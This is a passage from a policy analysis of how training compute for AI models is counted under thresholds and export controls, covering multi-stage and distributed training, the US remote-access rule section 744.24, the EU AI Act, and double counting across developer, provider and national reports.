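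The combined figure would also include the customer's other work, so it could justify an inquiry but not show that a particular model had crossed the threshold.

### Between successive stages

Cumulative counting per model adds up the compute used across the stages of training, and the EU's version continues after release. It also covers "model expansion", one of the loopholes Ansari lists, in which a developer trains a small model, adds parameters and then trains it further.

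A developer's total may miss part of the training if the law counts by calendar year. A company that performs 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP between October and December and the same amount between January and March trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its total for each year can stay below that. A rolling twelve-month total would solve this problem. Cloud providers have more trouble linking stages of training because they don't see their customers' models and so can't tell whether a new job continues an old one.

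Training stages are harder to count together when the model is released openly between them. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute behind existing open models, but they note that a developer could then release its own half-trained model and exclude that compute too. They suggest that developers still count the compute behind any model they released openly within, say, six months before the new project began.

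Suppose a developer openly releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds another 6 × 10^24. It reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if it starts the second stage after five months, but only 6 × 10^24 if it waits seven. The European Commission's rules have no such time limit, so the developer would be over the EU threshold either way. But those rules still leave the gap described earlier, which arises when an unrelated company adds less than a third of the original compute.

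According to Casper and colleagues, California's vetoed SB 1047 had a secondary threshold for further development of a model that the bill already covered. This would have caught a small addition to a very large model, but not two medium-sized stages that cross the main threshold only when their compute is added together.

### Why distance makes training difficult

Developers usually train several copies of a model at once, each on a different share of the data. At every step, each copy produces a gradient, a list of corrections with one number per parameter. The machines average the gradients and apply the result to every copy before the next step.

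For a model with 72 billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit numbers is 144 gigabytes. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the speed of links between machines in a data centre as tens of gigabytes per second, so exchanging the gradient there takes seconds. Sending it once over an internet connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would take more than three hours. In a recent run with a model of this size, each step took about 40 seconds of computing, so chips waiting for each transfer would be idle more than 99% of the time.

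DiLoCo, a method introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site starts with the same shared model and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average their changes and update the shared model:

new shared model = old shared model + α × average change across sites

Here α sets the size of the update. Every site then resumes training from the new shared model. The sites' copies diverge between exchanges, so the model can perform worse if the exchanges are too far apart.

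Newer methods also make each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each group of machines sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. The groups also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than with a full exchange after every step.

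### How large these runs have become

The compute figures in this table use the approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Machines | Parameters and tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
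| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a centralised run |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. A late July 2026 opinion piece in Fair Observer, *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, still treated a 72-billion-parameter run as the record. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in the state laws. Its average number of groups and batch size imply about 80 days of training, so the same machines would need more than four years to reach the EU's threshold. By comparison, Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3 405B, according to Avraham and colleagues.

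The 94.5% is the share of time the chips spent computing instead of exchanging results, not their utilisation. It is hard to reconcile with the 500-megabit-per-second connection that Lidin and colleagues assume. With the compression they describe, each group would have to download more than 30 gigabytes per round, which would take at least eight minutes at that speed. At eight minutes, the chips would have been computing only about 70% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds, so each group probably had a much faster connection.

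The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, an older model that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. The two developers used different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of distance. Consilience, another model trained over the internet, has 40 billion parameters. When Lidin and colleagues tested it, it had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP) and scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing.

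Pluralis-8B is smaller but was trained under harder conditions. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The 63% means the run needed about 1.6 times as much pooled computing power per token as a conventional run on H100s. This inefficiency doesn't change the reported compute under a rule that counts operations from parameters and tokens. But it raises the number of chip-hours, so a provider's records would make a divided run look larger.

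The compute used in the largest run grew eightfold in the about fifteen months between the INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B reports. At that pace, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028, but two runs are too few for a reliable forecast. Recruiting enough machines may be a bigger obstacle than connecting them.

### A company's own sites and volunteers' machines

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and "decentralised" for training in which contributors pool their machines without central coordination. The two share some methods, but they pose different problems for regulators.

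Frontier developers already divide training between sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were. The main motive is electricity. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, and cited projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030, which is difficult to supply in one place. Large companies could connect their sites with some of the spare fibre-optic cable across the United States instead of relying on ordinary internet connections. They have not disclosed how much efficiency they lose by dividing training, and the figures for volunteer runs are a poor guide.

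Splitting training between sites doesn't affect the company's own count, whether by run or by developer, but it matters for rules that count each cluster separately. Suppose a company links two sites with 60,000 H100s each. Each site has a peak of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, so neither would have reached the 10^20 threshold in Executive Order 14110. Together they exceed it, and at 40% utilisation they could complete 10^26 FLOP in 24 days. A register should therefore record the links between sites as well as the chips at each one. The US rule of November 2026 has a provision on "linked data centers".

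Who should report is less obvious when volunteers supply the machines. Some contributors own their machines, so no cloud provider has records of them. But both of the 2026 runs had an organiser, which is the sensible choice for a legal duty to report. Covenant AI prepared the training data and adjusted the settings during the run. Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, ran a gatekeeper program that admitted new machines and assigned each to one of the model's seven parts. No contributor had the whole model, but Pluralis could still calculate the total compute from the number of parameters and training tokens.

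The organiser would need to know whether to count work it rejected. In Covenant-72B's training, an average of 24.4 groups submitted updates each round, but only 16.9 had theirs used. If the rejected groups did as much computing as the others, including their work would raise the total by about 44%, to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Some projects aim to have no organiser. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that none had yet succeeded. If one succeeds, there may be no company to report the run and nobody who can stop it. Casper and colleagues say that detailed standards will have to deal with crowdsourced training but don't propose a rule.

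At today's thresholds, this is mostly a problem for the future, but it would matter immediately under MIRI's draft treaty. Pluralis-8B was large enough to need approval under the draft, but an ordinary consumer machine is far below the size at which a cluster must be declared. Inspectors who checked only declared clusters would have missed most of the machines involved.

### Between affiliated companies

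Suppose a parent company owns two subsidiaries, and each performs 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of the training for one model. A cumulative count for the model gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while a count by legal entity gives 0.6 × 10^26 for each subsidiary. A cloud provider serving both would see two customers unless it checked who owned them.

California, New York and Illinois already add affiliates' revenue together, and lawmakers could use the same definition of an affiliate to add up a group's compute. But that definition depends on control, so if three companies each own a third of a joint venture and none controls it, they aren't affiliates.

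Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership to develop a model as one developer. This would cover the joint venture and two independent companies that agree to take turns training a model and release it openly at each stage. Without a formal agreement, the rule wouldn't apply, and a regulator would need other evidence that the companies had coordinated.

A partnership rule works best when the law counts compute by model, because the rule then combines only the compute that went into the shared model. If the law counts all the compute a company uses in a year, someone has to decide how much of each partner's other work to include. Otherwise, a cloud company that helps a developer train one model might have to add the compute for all of that developer's research to its own total.

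### Who would divide a run to avoid a threshold?

The known examples of divided training come from developers who announced what they were doing, and none appears to have done it to avoid a compute threshold. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because a successful case might never become public. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed all their relevant runs. Kryś and colleagues were unsure how likely anyone was to try avoiding a threshold this way.

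Dividing a run usually makes it more expensive. The earlier run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $126 million, would cost about $7 million more if it lost only the 5.5% of time reported for Covenant-72B, and $74 million more with Pluralis-8B's efficiency. Nobody has published results at that scale, so the real cost could be outside this range. The developer would also have to do extra engineering and, with a method like DiLoCo, keep a full copy of the model at every site, which gives thieves more places to steal it from.

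A large company would gain little by splitting its training across several cloud providers to hide it if the threshold only required it to notify a regulator and test its model. The company probably intends to sell the model, and its customers and cloud providers could end their contracts if they discovered that it had hidden the training. The cloud providers would also have records that could expose it.

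Dividing a run is more tempting for a developer just above the threshold, because a small change in the reported figure removes all the duties. But it would be easier for that developer to train slightly less or use an exclusion in the counting rules. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could get under the EU threshold by cutting its training compute by less than a tenth.

A developer has more reason to accept the extra cost of dividing a run if it couldn't get permission to train the model at all, for instance because of a treaty limit or a ban on serving a particular customer. Strict limits therefore need stronger rules for joining records than a duty to notify does. Heim and colleagues expect the incentive to disguise training to grow as frontier models become more profitable and more useful to criminals.

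## What happens when chips, customers and models are in different countries?

The chips that train a model, the company that uses them and the customers who buy the result can all be in different countries. Companies ship chips across borders as ordinary freight, and data centres rent computing power to foreign customers. Copying a finished model to another country transfers the results of its training.

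Shipping chips to another country affects national totals more than totals by cloud provider or training run. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia imports 10,000 H100s and later sends 4,000 of them to China without declaring them. American export records and Malaysian import records would still show 10,000 chips in Malaysia, so Malaysia's total would be too high and China's too low. The error can be large, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

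If a Malaysian data centre keeps its chips and rents them to a Chinese company, the chip counts stay correct. But the computing power that the Chinese company uses is included in Malaysia's total and left out of China's. The operator knows how much computing power it rented out, and it knows who used it unless the customer is a reseller.

A copied model is harder to trace because it is only a file. At 16 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model from the opening example is about 2 terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Training it took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but no data centre or cloud provider in the receiving country has a record of that computation.

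| What crosses the border | Country's total | Provider's records | Developer's total | Count per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Wrong if nobody declares the shipment | End when the chips leave | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Rented computing power | Right about chips, but not about who uses them | Show direct customers, but not a reseller's | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A finished model | Omits the training | Omit the training | Omits the training if someone else did it | Still correct if the figure is known where the model is used |

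The developer and the training run look like the best units here, but both work only if the developer reports to the government that wants the figure. A Chinese company has no general duty to tell the US government what it trains. The United States has therefore tried to control the chips and the companies that hold them.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips they couldn't buy

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. It extended them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that BIS repeated this requirement in May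 2026 because companies were unsure whether it still applied to foreign subsidiaries.

The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting out computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there supplied computing power to customers in China, apparently legally, though some of the chips were probably also diverted to China.

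BIS had encouraged the belief that renting chips was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. The AI Diffusion Rule might have limited such services, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

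Some direct sales also became subject to conditions on remote access. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since January, officials review applications to export certain chips to China case by case. Their review includes customer checks meant to prevent unauthorised remote access.

### Section 744.24

The main US response to renting advanced chips remotely is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the government's terminology.

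The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power. Those countries are Macau and 22 others under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS decides each application on its merits, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

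The rule can also affect chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, then needs a licence. Anyone who supplies chips without a licence must warn the buyer of this requirement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

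BIS gave data centres already providing this much computing power 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it isn't clear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The rule's preamble refers to data centres "providing" the service before publication, so a contract signed in October for a service starting in December may not qualify.

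In effect, BIS combines two reporting units. It measures capacity at the provider, but the nationality of the provider's customers determines whether that capacity counts.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS doesn't convert the threshold of 12 million TPP into chips, but according to the National Law Review, exceeding it takes 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and five racks exceed the threshold.

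Dividing TPP by 16 gives the speed for 16-bit numbers, so 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that much capacity performs in a year:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but that depends on the assumptions. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips would perform twice as many operations per second and pass the threshold in a little over six months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years with 16-bit numbers and about five with 8-bit numbers.

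The threshold is low compared with the largest clusters, but a Chinese company could still do useful work below it. At $1.80 per chip-hour, it could rent almost 758 H100s for about $12 million a year. In about four months, using 16-bit numbers, it could train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

The rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once but not for how long. A company that rents 750 H100s stays below the threshold indefinitely, although at 40% utilisation the chips will perform 10^25 FLOP in about thirteen months.

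### Whose capacity counts together

BIS applies the threshold to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that digital links count if the sites share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that puts 700 H100s for the same Chinese customer in each of four buildings and runs them as one system therefore can't count each building separately.

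The threshold appears to apply separately to data centres that are not linked. If a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, its 3,000 chips can perform about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, but no provider exceeds the threshold.

If the company used all 3,000 chips to train one model, BIS could argue that the shared workload linked the four sites. BIS would find it harder to show that any provider knew about the link, since each would see only its own part of the traffic. If the company instead trained a separate model at each site, no shared workload would link them.

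It is also unclear whether BIS counts several customers of the same data centre together. The opening pages of the rule refer in one place to "an entity" with headquarters in a listed country and in another to "companies". The law firms' summaries differ in the same way, as Katten refers to a company, while Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to entities.

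Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 400 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies. Together they have about 32 million TPP, well above the threshold, but each has only about 6.3 million. The data centre needs a licence only if BIS adds the customers' TPP together. A cautious provider will assume that it does. Adding them together is also easier to administer, because nobody has to find out whether the five companies are secretly working together.

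### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller usually doesn't know who will rent its chips. To show that it lacked "knowledge" of a prohibited use, it now has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

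Under the export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This corrects a weakness of the 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, which gave providers a reason not to ask. Under section 744.24, a data centre that doesn't ask may be unable to buy more chips.

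The law firms disagree somewhat about how much ownership matters. Katten and the National Law Review describe a test based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Under that test, a Singaporean company's Chinese minority shareholder might come up in the checks without changing whether a licence is needed. Jones Day describes a broader test that also covers companies owned or controlled by people in a listed country.

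The rule also covers indirect access. If a reseller rents 2,000 H100s in Indonesia and passes them on to a Chinese developer, the data centre can't rely on the reseller's nationality to avoid the rule. According to Katten, the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the listed countries. A Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a client in Beijing could therefore bring the data centre it rents from under the rule.

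These checks require more information than a cloud provider ordinarily records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the right to ask about their customers' customers or how the chips are used. This is especially difficult for colocation companies, because their tenants may have customers of their own.

### The licence rule for five countries

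Section 744.24 targets rentals. To deal with chips that disappear after delivery, BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS is concerned about chips being diverted from these countries to places such as China. The licence requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight note that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for companies the government has already approved.

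Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries, provided someone files monthly reports. Law firms differ on who must file them. Katten writes that the American recipients must, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the duty to the company that exports or transfers the chips. The second reading fits export law better, since the exporter normally needs the licence.

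The exemption applies only to this licence requirement. If an American company rents more than 12 million TPP of its capacity in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, section 744.24 still applies.

Together, licence applications and monthly reports should give the US government a fairly current picture of legal chip shipments to these countries, but they won't show whether the chips are still there six months later. Malaysia's planned disclosure law could help, because officials could compare the chips that data centres declare with those that exporters report sending.

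BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This gives a host country a strong reason to monitor its data centres, even if it has no other interest in who trains which models.

### What the US rule leaves out

Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. As the National Law Review points out, the rule therefore doesn't by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Texas that it would need a licence to use in Thailand.

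The US government has more power to investigate a data centre at home than one abroad, but it may have less routine information about it. The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers never became a final rule. A Chinese company that rented 32,500 H100s in Texas for 90 days could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP without either of these rules requiring a licence or a report.

The licence requirement also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the chips that train a recommender can usually train a language model too. If a Chinese social media company rented 5,000 H100s for recommendations and trained a language model on them instead, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two months. The provider would have trouble noticing, because the classifiers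 described earlier distinguish training from inference, and both jobs are training.

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent American chips may design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The new rule makes this harder by narrowing the ways a factory can show that such a chip is exempt. The rule can't stop the production of chips that don't depend on US technology, and a national total for China would also have to include those chips.

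### Early reactions and the dispute over authority

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, called the rule "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider it the most significant expansion of controls on advanced computing so far under the Trump administration. Katten see some good news for data centres in allied countries, since the rule doesn't ban them from buying American chips.

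The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations, and WilmerHale interprets it as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

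WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, but the rule appears to extend that power to a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but WilmerHale still described it as a proposal in November.

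BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The claim is most convincing when a supplier ships chips knowing what the data centre will use them for, because export controls have long depended on the end use of goods. It is less convincing when the chips have been abroad for years and only the customer changes. BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. But a court might not accept that renting time on a machine makes someone its end user, especially given the agency's earlier advice about computing services.

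According to the National Law Review, BIS now interprets the 2023 rule as having always covered rentals in which a company from a listed country is the main user of a data centre. The threshold for being the main user is 50%. A data centre with 500 H100s that rented 300 of them to a Chinese company would be well below 12 million TPP, but it might have needed a licence since November 2023.

The article is openly sarcastic about this interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice and its support for a new law. Companies that relied on that advice would have a reasonable complaint if BIS punished them. But anyone who treats the 12 million threshold as a safe harbour is taking a risk, because the older rule may apply below it.

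### Copied models and the European approach

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to control finished models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it required a licence to export the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed this control.

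The rules therefore treat training a model for a client differently from sending the client a copy, even though the client ends up with the same model. If a Singaporean firm trains a model for a Beijing client on 2,000 rented H100s in Malaysia, the data centre may need a licence. If it trains the model in Texas and sends the client a copy of the weights, section 744.24 doesn't apply, and neither does the control on weights, which has been repealed.

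The control on model weights excluded open models from the beginning. Anyone can download them, and a licence requirement would be hard to enforce after publication.

The EU's AI Act avoids many of these problems because its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, regardless of the chips' location or the developer's nationality. A Chinese company that trains a model with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in Thailand has to notify the European Commission if it sells the model in the EU. A provider outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative inside it, so that officials have someone to contact.

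The table compares the Act with section 744.24 for a model that a company trains by renting 3,000 H100s for a year.

| Who trains the model, and where | Where the company sells it | Licence under section 744.24? | Notification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in Thailand | EU | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company in Thailand | China only | Yes | No |
| Chinese company in Texas | China only | No | No |
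| American company in Thailand | EU | No | Yes |

Market access gives the EU leverage over companies that want European customers. But a company that becomes the provider by building someone else's model into a European product may have to estimate the training compute of a model it knows little about. The estimate is easy if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. Otherwise, the company has to guess what hardware was used and how, or ask the developer, which has no obligation to answer.

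The European approach does not cover models that never reach the European market. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, sell it only in Asia and have no obligations to the Commission, even if criminals later used that model to attack European hospitals over the internet. Section 744.24 might have affected the training, but only if the customer came from a listed country and rented enough chips outside the United States.

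Purely internal models are another gap. Under the Commission's test for internal use, a model that a company uses internally to answer customers' questions would count as on the market, but one that a developer uses only to speed up its own research probably wouldn't. Such a model could help its developer build much more capable successors, and the developer might not notify the Commission until it planned to sell one of them in Europe.

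## When is compute counted twice, or not at all?

The same training run can appear in a developer's notification to the European Commission, two cloud providers' records and three countries' chip registers. Even if every report is correct, adding them together counts the same operations several times. Compute can also be missing from every report, because each reporter's rules make someone else responsible for reporting it.

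Double counting does little harm when reports serve only to alert an agency to large training runs. If a developer and its provider both report a run above 10^26 FLOP, the agency can ignore the duplicate. Double counting matters much more under a cap. If a group of countries agrees to limit its members' combined training to 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP uses 40% of that allowance. Counted three times, the same run adds 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to the total, and the group appears to have exceeded its limit. Duplicates also distort a country's share of the world total.

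Uncounted compute can hide the one run that a trigger was meant to catch, and under a cap it lets somebody exceed the limit.

### The ledger for one run

In the opening example, a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, using provider A's chips in country X, provider B's chips in country Y, and its own cluster in country Z. The table adds up every report on that run, in units of 10^26 FLOP, with each country counting the compute done on its territory.

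| Who reports | Provider A's chips | Provider B's chips | Developer's own chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Providers | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.9 |
| Countries | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| All reports | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The reports add up to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the run used 1.2 × 10^26. Dividing by a fixed number can't correct this, because the reports count the rented compute three times and the developer's own compute twice. The total for the same run would be 3.6 × 10^26 if the developer had rented all the chips and 2.4 × 10^26 if it had owned them all. A reseller between provider A and the developer would add another 0.5 × 10^26 if it also had to report.

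### When countries use different rules

The three countries' totals add up correctly only because all three count by location. Suppose instead that X counts the chips its companies own, wherever they are, while Y and Z still count the chips on their territory. Provider B and the developer are headquartered in X, and provider A in Y.

| Part of the run | X, by headquarters | Y, by location | Z, by location | Times counted |
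|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on provider A's chips in X | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 on provider B's chips in Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 2 |
| 0.3 on the developer's chips in Z | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The countries have now counted 0.7 twice and missed 0.5 altogether. These errors partly cancel, so the national totals add up to 1.4, which is only a sixth too high and could be mistaken for a rounding problem. X's share of the total is 50% under these mixed rules, compared with 42% if everyone counts by location and 58% if everyone counts by headquarters.

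ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Malaysia's planned register would include any of those chips that are in Malaysia and under US export controls, so adding the two totals would count those chips twice.

### Models built on other models

Compute can also enter a total twice when developers build new models from old ones. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national databases of frontier models and had to decide what counts as a separate entry. They note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it and had since grown to at least fifty. If fifty models were built from the base model in the ledger and each model's total included the base model's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, those totals would add up to at least 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

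Suppose a base model takes 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and three other companies each train it further, adding 0.05 × 10^26, 0.10 × 10^26 and 0.40 × 10^26 FLOP. The real total is 1.55 × 10^26 FLOP. There are at least three ways to record this compute.

| Method | Base | First model | Second model | Third model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 4.55 |
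| Added compute only | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| Threshold share (one third) | 1.00 | – | – | 1.40 | 2.40 |

Full inheritance counts all the compute that led to a model. *Keep the Future Human* defines this as a "compute causal graph", the set of computations whose results could have changed the model's output. The graph goes back through data preparation and earlier models, and stops where a human significantly changed the input. A distilled model's total therefore includes the compute used to train its teacher, while trials that a human discarded don't count. The proposal limits each model's total to 10^27 FLOP, so it does no harm to count a shared base model's compute in the total of every model built on it.

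Because the graph is a set, it should also include each computation only once within a single model's history. Suppose a student model learns from two teachers built on the same base model. The base took 1.0 units of compute, the teachers added 0.1 and 0.2, and the student's own training took 0.1. The correct total is 1.4. Adding the teachers' published totals to the student's own compute would give 2.4, because that counts the base twice.

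Counting only the added compute is the right method for a sum, provided the base has its own entry. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, uses it for distillation:

compute = 6 × student parameters × training tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × training tokens + 2 × student parameters × generated tokens

The middle term covers the teacher's scoring of every sequence the student trains on, and the last applies only if the student generates text during training. For a student with 100 billion parameters, a teacher with one trillion and 10 trillion training tokens, the student's training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the teacher's scoring takes 2 × 10^25. The formula excludes the compute used to train the teacher. That is correct for a total that already includes the teacher, but it makes the figure for the student alone much lower than the compute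 needed to produce it.

The threshold-share method is the European rule that makes a company the provider of a modified model if it adds more than a third of the original compute. The rule determines who is responsible for a model, and summing its results doesn't give a useful total. In the example, the sum counts the base model's compute twice and omits the two smaller additions. Leaving out small additions avoids the repeated measuring that Heim and Koessler objected to, but fine-tuning isn't always small. They mention Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

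The European guidelines aren't entirely clear about which method applies to a provider's own variants. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a distilled variant or a quantised one (whose parameters use fewer bits) counts as general-purpose if the original did, because the original's compute counts too. This is sensible for a quantised copy, but for a distilled model it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a student's provider can leave out the teacher's training. The student in the distillation example above totals 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP without its teacher's training. If the teacher is the model in the ledger, including its training raises the total to 1.46 × 10^26 FLOP, more than five times as much.

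A regulator could instead divide the base model's compute among the models built on it. The sum would then be correct, but each model's figure would fall whenever somebody released another variant, making it unsuitable for a threshold. A better approach would be a register that records each piece of training once and lists the models it started from. Officials could add up the entries for a total, or follow the links back to find all the training that went into one model.

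### A number for each run

A register like that needs a common identifier. McKernon and colleagues would require a unique name for every model version and let developers group similar versions into families. A developer would file a complete new entry only if a version exceeded the family's previous maximum size, compute or training data by 20%, or passed a similar test of dangerous capabilities. Other versions filed within a few years of the first would need only a name.

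This reduces paperwork, but model names are an awkward basis for adding up compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that it is still unsettled how much a company must change a model before it counts as a new one. A number for each run would avoid the question, because a fine-tuning job would get its own number whether or not the result counted as a new model.

*SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling laws, shows how such numbers would help. Its data contain several records from the same training run, so it groups records by run, takes the largest figure in each group and adds these figures together. If a developer saves a model at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^26.

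Taking the larger figure would not work for the providers in the ledger, because their figures of 0.5 and 0.4 cover different parts of the run and add up to 0.9. Providers would therefore have to state in each report whether the figure covers the whole run so far or only part of it.

Some developers already keep suitable records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that trained DeepSeek-V4 models further, describes a chain of files that begins with continued pre-training and ends with benchmark tests. The project stores each stage's record both in a central registry and beside the files it describes, so the record stays with the model even if the registry is unavailable. But the chain does not include DeepSeek's original training, so the developer would have to add a link to that training.

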